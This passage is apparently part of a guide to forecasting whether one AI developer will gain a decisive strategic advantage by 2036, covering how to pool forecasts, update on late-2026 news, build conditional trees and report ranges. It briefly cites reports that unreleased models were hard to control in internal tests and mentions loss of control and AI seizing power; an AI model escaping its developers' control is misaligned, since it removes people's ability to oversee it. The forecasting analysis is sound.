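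When forecasters have different evidence, the right estimate can lie outside the range of their forecasts, so no average will produce it. Suppose two forecasters both started at 10%, then saw independent pieces of evidence, and each now says 30%. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. Someone who has both should multiply the starting odds by 3.9 twice, which gives 62%. Averaging gives 30%, which counts only one piece of evidence. In AI forecasting most people have seen much the same evidence, so moving a pooled estimate beyond the individual forecasts in this way is rarely justified.

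The combined forecast should also be less certain than a typical person's. Karger and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. Including both makes the spread about 1.4 times (the square root of two) as wide as one person's. The median expert's middle 50% range for AGI, assuming it comes this century, is 2039 to 2065. If the same even split applies to this question, the group's range should cover about 37 years instead of 26.

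There are few published figures for the running question and their definitions differ, so the forecaster should first convert each figure to the same event and then take the mean of the sources that seem independent. Combining the raw figures of 75%, 64%, 33% and 30% would produce a number that doesn't estimate the probability of any one event.

### When to move towards the crowd

Philosophers disagree about how far people should change their minds when others disagree with them. In an example from David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other calculates $45. On the *equal-weight view*, each should now think the two answers equally likely, because neither had reason beforehand to expect to be more accurate. On the *steadfast view*, the friend who did the sum correctly has a good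 reason to believe $43, and the other's mistake doesn't take that reason away.

The equal-weight view is more convincing for the bill, because the friend who made the mistake feels just as sure as the one who didn't. But if one friend said that each share was more than the whole bill, the other could safely ignore that answer. The view also applies only to equally reliable people, and few people who give figures about transformative AI have a long enough record to show that they are. Some panels do have good general records, but they have tended to underestimate recent AI progress, which is a reason to move less than halfway towards their estimates.

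Forecasters have good reason to keep an estimate that differs from the crowd's when they know something the crowd doesn't. An employee may have seen how far ahead a company's unreleased systems are. An outsider may have found that a popular model's result depends on where the range for one input ends. The most common reason is that the crowd answered a different question. Being convinced by one's own argument is not enough, because everyone else in the crowd is convinced by theirs.

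At the workshop on the American government's role, the experts averaged 40% and the professional forecasters 28%. Discussion changed their estimates very little, although everyone had seen the same 35 past technologies. The organisers took this as a sign that the uncertainty is hard to resolve. Three hours may also be too short for people to give up views they have held for years.

If everyone deferred completely and reported the crowd's estimate, that estimate would stop gaining new information from the crowd's members. Forecasters can avoid this by writing down their own estimate before they look at anyone else's, and a second one afterwards. They should act on the second estimate and give the first to anyone who is collecting estimates.

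Suppose a forecaster's own estimate for the running question is the 17.5% from the breakdown, and the only outside estimate is the 5% converted from Metaculus. Weighting them equally would give 11%. But the 5% depends on three invented inputs and on a group that may be only as informative as two independent people, so giving it a quarter of the weight seems generous enough. The combined estimate is then about **14%**. An employee who knew that one company had a secret two-year lead could reasonably go well above 17.5%, whatever the crowd's estimate.

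## Revise the estimate as evidence comes in

News about AI arrives every week, so the combined estimate of 14% will soon need revising. How far an item of news should move the estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that news if some developer is going to hold a decisive strategic advantage before the end of 2036, divided by its probability if none is. The forecaster has to guess both probabilities.

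Suppose a forecaster gives a transformative AI outcome a 10% probability, then sees news that had a probability of 0.6 if the outcome will happen and 0.3 if it won't (these figures are invented). The news is twice as likely if the outcome will happen, so by Bayes' rule the odds double from 1:9 to 2:9, and the forecaster's estimate rises to about 18%.

People often estimate how likely the evidence is if a dominant developer is coming, but not how likely it is if none is. Suppose the probability of an impressive new model next spring is 0.95 in the first case and 0.90 in the second. The ratio is 1.06, so seeing that model raises an estimate of 10% to only 10.5%.

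### Today's credence and tomorrow's

In the first example, the news has a total probability of 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 33%. If it doesn't arrive, the ratio is 0.4/0.7 and the credence falls to 6%. The average of the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.33 × 18.2% + 0.67 × 6.0%, which is 10% again. This is always true for a coherent forecaster:

credence today = P(news) × credence after the news + P(no news) × credence without it.

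The principle Yudkowsky calls *conservation of expected evidence* forbids counting both an event and its absence as support for the same claim. Someone who would take the release of a powerful model as evidence that its developer is far ahead can't also take a delay as evidence that the developer is hiding something better.

The rule also means that a forecaster who expects, on average, to be more worried next year should be more worried now. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes this complaint about people who were alarmed by a recent report on Anthropic. Insiders had been saying for months that their private information was alarming, so outsiders could have guessed that seeing some of it would alarm them too.

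A forecaster may still expect the next change to be downwards. If there is a 2% chance that next year's news will raise a credence from 10% to 60%, the credence must fall to about 9% in the other 98% of cases. On a question like this one, a forecaster should expect small declines in most years and a rare large jump.

### The evidence of late 2026

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

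METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

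METR's finding bears mainly on one step of the earlier breakdown, whether AI takes over AI research in time, which had a probability of 0.7. Suppose a finding like this had a probability of 0.5 if that will happen and 0.25 if it won't (invented figures). The ratio of 2 raises the 0.7 to 0.82. But the main route to dominance also requires the lead to grow and the leader to keep it, so the route's probability rises only from 10.5% to 12.4%. The finding is therefore only 1.2 times as likely if dominance will come by that route as if it won't. Even certainty about automation would raise the route's probability only to 15%, a ratio of 1.5, which is the most that evidence about automation alone can support.

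The ratio would be larger if METR had shown that Anthropic was speeding up more than its rivals, but METR examined only one company. If OpenAI and Google have sped up equally, none of the three has gained on the others, although a lead of a few months now represents more progress than it used to. Public alarm about the finding could also make a halt more likely.

On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, who said that the models were hard to control in internal tests and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones in-house. A developer that stops selling its best system gives rivals less to copy, which makes a growing lead more likely, but two companies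 in the same position look like a close race. A system that its developer can't control gives the developer no advantage, and it makes a loss of control or a halt more likely, both of which count as a no. Some of the news was also already public, since unreleased models had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and solutions to hundreds of other mathematical problems, so a likelihood ratio of 1.1 seems generous.

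Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, fewer than outsiders had assumed. If algorithms matter most, a developer with a secret method could pull ahead of rivals that own just as many chips. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their data.

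The same facts also count against a lasting lead, because ideas are harder to contain than data centres and cheaper training lets more developers compete. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, takes the low figure as bad news for anyone hoping to slow the spread of AI. One commenter points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The ratio should stay at 1 because there are reasonable arguments on both sides and no way to weigh them precisely.

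The last item is Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this delay very substantial in such a close race. A company might accept a six-week delay because it is far enough ahead to keep its lead, or it might be giving rivals a chance to catch up. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) notes that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work, which would slow it further.

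The delay may matter very little in either direction. Smaller experiments continue during it, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project calculated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Their colleague Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that America's lead over China is far too short for the many years of slowdown that the project thinks safety requires. A likelihood ratio slightly below 1 is reasonable, because a leader is a little more likely to give up time voluntarily in a world where nobody ends up dominant.

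| News | Probability if dominance is coming | Probability if it is not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster progress at Anthropic | 0.50 | 0.42 | 1.2 |
| Stronger unreleased models at two companies | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.1 |
| Algorithms matter more than computing power | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Six-week training delay | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

All the probabilities in the table are illustrative. Multiplying the ratios gives 1.25, which would raise the estimate from 14% to 17%. But the items overlap, because METR's estimate already included unreleased models, so anyone who had read it should have found the Axios report less surprising. If that report's ratio is 1.0 for such a reader, the estimate rises only to **16%**.

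The calculation assumes that the forecaster chose the 14%, and the 0.7 for automated research behind it, before November. Otherwise METR's finding counts twice.

### One fact, many reports

Within a week of METR's assessment, ABC News had covered it in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), and Lorica, Mowshowitz and others had written about it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and saw only the public version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses what Anthropic left out.

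A reader who saw all six pieces and multiplied the odds by 1.2 for each would go from 14% to 33%. The correct update is to multiply by 1.2 once, then adjust for any new fact or argument in the later pieces. A forecaster can avoid this mistake by tracing each report back to the original observation and keeping one entry per observation instead of one per article.

### What outsiders can't see

Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Including the internal models makes the acceleration much clearer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) identifies three unreleased models on Kaplan's charts, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

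OpenAI had published a similar chart two weeks earlier that included one of its unreleased models. Both charts show *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it by trial and error to solve problems. Much of a model's usefulness comes from that later training, so the charts can't show which company is ahead. Two developers whose public models are seven weeks apart could have equally capable unreleased models, or be many months apart.

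Even a close inspection may not settle the matter for the public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said the aim was to remove information that could help other developers go faster. A company would probably redact useful details whether its lead was large, small or nonexistent, so the redactions have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and are weak evidence that Anthropic knows something its rivals don't.

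METR could still publish its main conclusions, which are evidence even to readers who can't see what they were based on. How strong that evidence is depends on how often METR would reach such conclusions if they were false. Mowshowitz thinks the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. METR is more cautious, and writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

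Companies' public statements can also be less precise than their private estimates. Brinsa reports that in August Anthropic publicly described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was defensible, but few readers would have guessed a figure so close to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

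Numbers that a company chooses to publish are hard to interpret even when they are accurate. Anthropic announced that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this figure and some standard economic assumptions that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, but some of his colleagues disagreed.

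An announcement of rapid progress can be evidence against a secret lead, because a company with such a lead may have reasons to keep quiet. Suppose a developer with a long secret lead has a 0.3 probability of announcing rapid progress, because it fears attention, and a developer without one has a 0.5 probability, because it wants investors (invented figures). The likelihood ratio is then 0.6, so the announcement multiplies the odds of a secret lead by 0.6, even if it is true.

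### Name the observations in advance

A forecaster can decide beforehand which observations would change the estimate, and by how much. Otherwise, it is easy to find reasons after an event why it mattered a lot or not at all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *conditional trees* plan these updates in advance, using questions that will be settled early and whose answers would be most informative about the final outcome. Each answer leads to a branch with its own follow-up question and credence.

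Here is a small tree for the running question, with invented figures:

- There is a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 AI does most of the AI research at the leading developer.
  - If so, there is a 20% chance that the nearest rival is more than nine months behind. The credence in a dominant developer is then 38%.
  - If the rival is closer, the credence is 17%.
- There is a 40% chance that AI does not do most of the research by then.
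  - If so, there is a 3% chance of a gap of more than nine months, which gives a credence of 20%.
  - If the rival is closer, the credence is 8%.

The average of the four credences, weighted by their probabilities, is 16%. This equals today's estimate, as it should under the rule on expected credences. If the average were 25%, either the tree or today's estimate would be wrong.

Sytsma recommends choosing questions that would detect a change of regime as well as milestones in capability. In a race between developers, the important change would be from gaps that tend to close to gaps that tend to grow. If three companies pass a difficult test within weeks of one another, that is a milestone but weak evidence about the regime. A lead that measures two, three, five and then eight months at successive half-yearly checks is strong evidence, although none of those leads is large. Sytsma suggests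 tracking how fast the use of AI spreads, how much the leader invests in hardware, and how much its models improve through use. Early warning matters because restrictions on the leader work less well once the gap is wide.

Sarma and colleagues suggest thresholds for rethinking a forecast, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks unaided, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both are useful for estimating when AI research will be automated, but neither shows whether one developer is getting ahead of the others. The indicators below bear more directly on the running question. Each is an event that may happen by the end of 2028, and each update starts from a credence of 16%.

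| Observation by the end of 2028 | Probability if dominance is coming | Probability if it is not | Credence if it happens | Credence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nearest rival is over nine months behind, counting unreleased systems | 0.30 | 0.10 | 36% | 13% |
| One developer controls over half the world's AI computing power | 0.10 | 0.02 | 49% | 15% |
| A leading developer keeps its best system in-house for a year | 0.45 | 0.30 | 22% | 13% |
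| A government takes over or merges its leading developers | 0.20 | 0.10 | 28% | 14% |
| The United States and China agree binding limits on capabilities | 0.05 | 0.15 | 6% | 18% |

These probabilities are also invented, and you can't simply multiply the rows together, because a developer with half the world's chips would probably also have a long lead.

An observation that would change the credence the most may be less useful to track than one with a smaller possible effect. Control of half the world's computing power would triple the credence, but it has only about a 3% chance, so finding out whether this has happened will move the credence by about two percentage points on average. The answer to the question about the nearest rival will move it by about five.

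Some of these indicators are easier to track than others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had less than a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so none of them was close to half. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's research is done by AI and how the company allocates its computing power, and says that outside evaluators will monitor such measures. Measuring the gap between unreleased systems, which matters more, would require similar access to several developers at once.

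### Under-reaction and over-reaction

A forecaster can under-react by dismissing each piece of evidence as too small to matter. Ten independent pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would raise a credence from 10% to 41%, but someone who ignores each one stays at 10%. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Yet six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Opus 5.5. Anyone who had to revise their estimate sharply in November had probably ignored several smaller reasons to revise it earlier.

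When people over-react, it is usually to the latest release. Someone who put the probability of a dominant developer at 10% in March 2023, and then applied a likelihood ratio of 1.3 in favour of that outcome each of the nine times the lead changed on Epoch's index, would have reached 54%. But those changes are mostly evidence that it is hard to stay in front.

Totals can also give a false impression of acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share rose, total growth would have accelerated even if each company's growth rate had stayed the same. For the running question, the difference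 between the two companies' growth rates is more informative than the total.

A forecaster's past revisions can show whether they under-react or over-react to evidence. If most revisions go in the same direction, the forecaster is probably moving too slowly. Sarma and colleagues report that expert forecasts of AGI have moved from mid-century towards the near term over the past five years. This looks like under-reaction, but a run of real surprises could produce the same pattern.

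If the changes to an estimate mostly cancel out, they are probably too large. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed that the squared changes in a coherent forecaster's credence, added up until the question is settled, should average p × (1 − p), where p is the starting credence. For a credence of 16%, that is about 0.13. A forecaster who moved up or down by ten percentage points every month would add 0.01 each time and reach that total in just over a year, even if the question took ten years to settle.

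## Decide whether to give one number, a range or no number

The revised estimate for the running question is 16%, but a forecaster could defend inputs that give very different answers. Davidson's method with a first-trial probability of 1/500 gives about 2%. In the breakdown, the total rises from 17.5% to 26% if the chance that the leader's advantage grows beyond reach is 0.55 instead of 0.3, and adjusting for the news of late 2026 raises it to 28%. Defensible answers therefore range from roughly 2% to 30%. The forecaster can report 16%, the whole range, or no figure.

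### The case for one number

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has a single credence in a claim. He starts with an example that seems to show the opposite. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you are asked how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. There are no statistics about such bags, and any exact answer, such as 54%, looks arbitrary. Many people would rather give a range like "between 10% and 80%".

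Elga's objection is that nobody can act sensibly on such a range. Suppose someone with that range for tomorrow's rain hears that two bets are coming, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both is a mistake. A person with a single credence never makes this mistake, because Bet A is attractive at any credence below 60% and Bet B at any credence above 40%. But for a person whose range is 10% to 80%, each bet is attractive at some credences in the range and unattractive at others. If that person may therefore refuse either bet, they may refuse both and miss out on the $5.

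A defender of ranges could add a rule that forbids this, but Elga finds fault with each such rule he considers. One rule is to bet as though the credence were the midpoint, 45%, but that makes the range pointless. Another says that anyone who refuses Bet A must plan to accept Bet B. Elga replies that Bet B pays the same whether or not Bet A came first, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

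In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that the argument fails against one rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst expected result across the whole range is best. Someone who follows this rule and thinks ahead will see that if they refuse Bet A, they will refuse Bet B too and gain nothing. If they accept Bet A, they will also accept Bet B, because a certain $5 is better than the risk of holding Bet A alone. They therefore take both. Oddly, though, the rule sometimes makes people pay to avoid learning relevant information.

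Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Elga's example is still a useful warning for a charitable funder. One grant might do good only if a developer becomes dominant, and another only if none does. A funder who judges each grant separately using the range from 2% to 30% could turn down both, even if together they were sure to do good.

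Elga requires each person to have a definite credence, but he does not claim that the evidence always supports only one figure. Two rational people could look at the same evidence about AI and settle on 5% and 25%.

### The case for a range

The opposing view also has a famous example, from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, because they know how many red marbles there are. Many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know exactly 60 marbles are blue or yellow.

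No single set of credences fits both choices. Preferring red to blue means thinking red is more likely, but preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" means thinking blue is more likely, since yellow appears in both options. A range can explain both choices, because red has a probability of exactly 1/3, blue's could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and people dislike bets whose odds they don't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes that some experiments find this pattern less common than people usually assume. People may also choose this way because they suspect that anyone offering them a bet has an advantage.

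A reviewer of Davidson's report on AGI made a similar objection. A forecaster would give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin they know is fair and to a coin they know nothing about, so the figure doesn't show how much they know. The reviewer wanted a set of probabilities with a weight on each, and a decision rule that accounts for the lack of confidence.

The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley developed this idea. They represent a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities, which works like a committee. Each member has precise, coherent credences and updates them by Bayes' rule, and the committee believes only what all its members agree on. For the running question, every member would agree that a dominant developer is less likely than not, but they would disagree about whether the chance is above 10%. Walley also interprets the range as betting prices.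 Someone with a range from 2% to 30% would pay up to $2 for a ticket that pays $100 if a developer becomes dominant, and would sell the ticket for $30 or more. Between those prices they would neither buy nor sell. Someone with a single credence of 16% would buy at any price below $16 and sell at any price above it.

People who prefer single credences have a good answer to the point about the two coins, which is that the credences are the same but new evidence moves them by different amounts. Under Laplace's rule, one head raises the chance of another from 50% to 67% if nobody has seen the coin tossed before. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, one more head raises it only to 50.5%. A forecaster can therefore give a single figure and say how far plausible news would move it. Adding this describes the difference between the coins, but it doesn't justify preferring to bet on the familiar one.

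### Two problems with ranges

The first problem is *dilation*, in which learning something makes a range wider. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, a person knows nothing about a claim, so their credence in it runs from 0 to 100%. A friend who knows whether the claim is true writes it on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting the true one on the heads side, and paints over the markings that show which side is heads. Before the toss, the person's credence in heads is 50%. The coin lands with the claim showing. It landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so the person's credence in heads now also runs from 0 to 100%. The same would have happened if the denial had been showing.

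This seems to break the rule that today's credence should equal the average of tomorrow's. A single credence follows the rule. Someone who gave the claim 16% would give heads 16% after seeing the claim or 84% after seeing the denial, and the average is 50%. Defenders of ranges reply that every member of the committee follows the rule in this way, and that only the range's outer limits are the same whichever statement is seen.

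News about AI can have a similar effect. If a developer stops publishing its test results, it may be hiding a large lead or an embarrassing failure. Committee members who disagree about which is more likely will move their estimates in opposite directions, and the range will widen even though the forecaster has learned something.

The second problem, *belief inertia*, is that a wide enough range never narrows. Suppose a forecaster's range covers every credence between 0 and 100%, and then evidence arrives that is 1,000 times as likely if a dominant developer is coming as if not. A starting credence of one in a million rises only to about one in a thousand, and lower ones end up lower still. Every final credence between 0 and 100% has a starting credence that leads to it, so the range is still 0 to 100%.

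Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that this problem affects nearly all beliefs if the range has to include every credence that the evidence allows. Before people have much evidence, almost every credence is allowed, so they start with ranges they can't learn from. They can avoid this by leaving out some extreme credences, but that takes the personal judgement that ranges were supposed to avoid. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that many kinds of imprecise credence don't have this problem. A range from 2% to 30% doesn't, since the same evidence would turn it into 95% to 99.8%. But a forecaster has to defend the choice of 2% and 30% as much as they would a single figure.

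### The case against using these figures in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, object to both single figures and ranges when governments use them. Their 2024 essay, AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is about the chance that AI causes human extinction, though much of it applies to dominance too. The argument starts from a political principle. A government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify this to them, so a probability needs a basis that a sceptic could accept. They then consider the possible bases in turn:

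1. **Past cases.** Extinction through AI has no suitable reference class. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution say nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
2. **Theory.** Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how rare large ones are. The future of AI depends on technical progress and government, for which there is no comparable theory.
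3. **Judgement.** What remains is forecasters' guesses, which vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction through AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times smaller.
4. **Track records.** Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI. Records also can't reveal people who overestimate very rare events. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability, and another does too but never says less than 1%. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

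Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such figures. They don't object to forecasts of narrower milestones, or to companies using risk estimates for their own decisions. They repeated the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they were still warning against drastic state action.

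The points about past cases and theory apply less completely to the running question. Cold War arms races are poor precedents for dominance through AI, but they are better than animal extinctions as precedents for human extinction. The point about rare events hardly applies, because 16% is not a tiny probability. If only 4% of someone's 16% forecasts came true, a hundred such forecasts would usually be enough to show that they were too high. There is still serious doubt about whether skill at other questions carries over to this one.

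Hickman, a Metaculus employee, replied to the essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Calling a risk "negligible" is a forecast, and readers differ widely in how they interpret such words. She also argues that changes in an estimate are informative. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 at 34%. Their estimate rose to 45% by 28 January and jumped to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, a practice Narayanan and Kapoor had not rejected. It supports a forecast about 2036 less well, because the Ukraine forecasters had past invasions to compare with and could see troops gathering at the border.

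More importantly, a government that refuses to give a number still has to decide what to do. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of damage if a developer became dominant. A government that considers only money and rejects the precaution is acting as though the chance of that happening were below 1%, whether or not anyone states a figure. One reader of the essay argued that if the risk is so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI would probably increase it. The reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but added that they should also do some good if it is high.

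Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That principle is reasonable for laws that ban or license AI systems, but it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on monitoring or a charity decide which research to fund. For those decisions, it is better to state a rough probability than to leave it implicit.

### What the choice changes

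A precaution is worth taking, on a simple comparison of costs and benefits, if the probability of the outcome is higher than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. The thresholds here are invented:

| Precaution | Worth taking above | With 16% | With 2% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators regularly compare unreleased systems | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Companies must sell any model they use internally | 10% | Yes | Not settled |
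| All work on more capable systems stops | 50% | No | No |

The single figure and the range lead to different decisions only on the second precaution. Two forecasters who say 2% and 30% would both accept the first precaution and reject the third, so they can stop arguing about those. Some people set the threshold for action very low. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions.

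More evidence would be valuable for the second precaution because it could change the decision. If the decision can't wait, one option is to minimise the largest possible regret, which is how far the chosen action's expected result falls short of the best action's. Suppose the precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. If the true probability is 2%, the expected benefit is only $2 million, so taking the precaution wastes $8 million. If it is 30%, the expected benefit is $30 million, so refusing gives up $20 million. Refusing has the larger possible regret, so this rule favours the precaution.

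Under the same rule, the precaution would be worth taking at any cost up to $16 million, the same limit as for someone with a credence of 16%. In a simple choice like this, minimising regret is the same as acting on the midpoint of the range. A more cautious rule, based only on the worst expected loss, would justify any cost up to $30 million, as though the probability were 30%. Someone who reports a range therefore also needs to choose a decision rule, and the ends of the range can affect the decision more than anything in the middle.

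### Plans that work in many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed *robust decision-making* for problems of deep uncertainty, such as long-term water supply. The analysis starts with the available policies, and probabilities come in only at the end:

1. List the policies, the uncertainties and the results that matter.
2. Use models to work out how each policy performs in a large number of possible futures.
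3. Find out what the futures in which a policy fails have in common.
4. Change the policy to reduce those failures, for example by adding a step that takes effect only if a warning sign appears.
5. Ask how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be before another policy was better.

This table uses three futures to show how the method works, though a real study may use thousands. The losses are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Sharing" means that the leading developer must give rivals access to its best system.

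| Policy | The race stays close | One developer pulls ahead over two years | One developer pulls ahead within weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Measure the gaps, and require sharing if one exceeds nine months | 3 | 15 | 90 |
| Require sharing now | 25 | 10 | 30 |

Measuring the gaps has little downside if the race stays close and works well if a lead opens slowly, but it fails if a lead opens too fast for anyone to react. Leaving the middle column aside, requiring sharing now is better only if the chance of a sudden lead is above 27%. People who can't agree on the exact chance may still agree that it is below 27%.

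The method still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the futures and estimate the losses. It works best when, as here, one policy does reasonably well in almost all of those futures.

In 2026, Sarma and colleagues, also at RAND, similarly recommended using AGI forecasts to choose and structure scenarios rather than to find one date to plan around. Governments prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The researchers suggest doing the same for AI, concentrating on scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and have had too little preparation. Some measures, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems, are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Others make sense only if it comes soon, and planners should say so. But nobody can prepare for everything, and calling a scenario "plausible"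 is a rough judgement of probability.

*Radical Optionality* and Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* recommend many of the same measures. Narayanan and Kapoor favour "no regret" policies, which help however AI develops, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government. *Radical Optionality* also argues for building up governments' capacity now, because that takes years and transformative AI could arrive within a decade. Their agreement doesn't extend to policies that help in some futures and do harm in others. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously support promoting competition, including through open releases of models, but accept that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Competition would probably also make it less likely that one developer becomes dominant, so a government that worries about both outcomes has to weigh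 one against the other.

### How to report the estimate

A report should give a figure, a range, the main assumptions and the evidence that would change the figure. With the inputs used so far, most of them invented, it could read:

> As of 5 December 2026, there is about a 16% chance that a single developer will hold a decisive strategic advantage before the end of 2036. Other defensible inputs give 2% to 30%. The estimate is based on a 70% chance that AI takes over most AI research in time, and a 30% chance that the leader's advantage then grows too large for rivals to overcome. It would rise to about 36% if the nearest rival were over nine months behind by the end of 2028, and fall to about 6% if the United States and China agreed to binding limits on capabilities. The estimate excludes an AI system seizing power for itself.

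The single figure lets others compare and combine estimates, and score this one later. The range shows which decisions the estimate is precise enough to settle. The report should explain that the range comes from changing the inputs, because readers may otherwise take "2% to 30%" for a margin of error like an opinion poll's.

Each end of the range needs a reason, and ignorance alone doesn't justify a bottom of 2% or a top of 30%. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and gives a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years a 5% chance, because anything lower would sound overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high.

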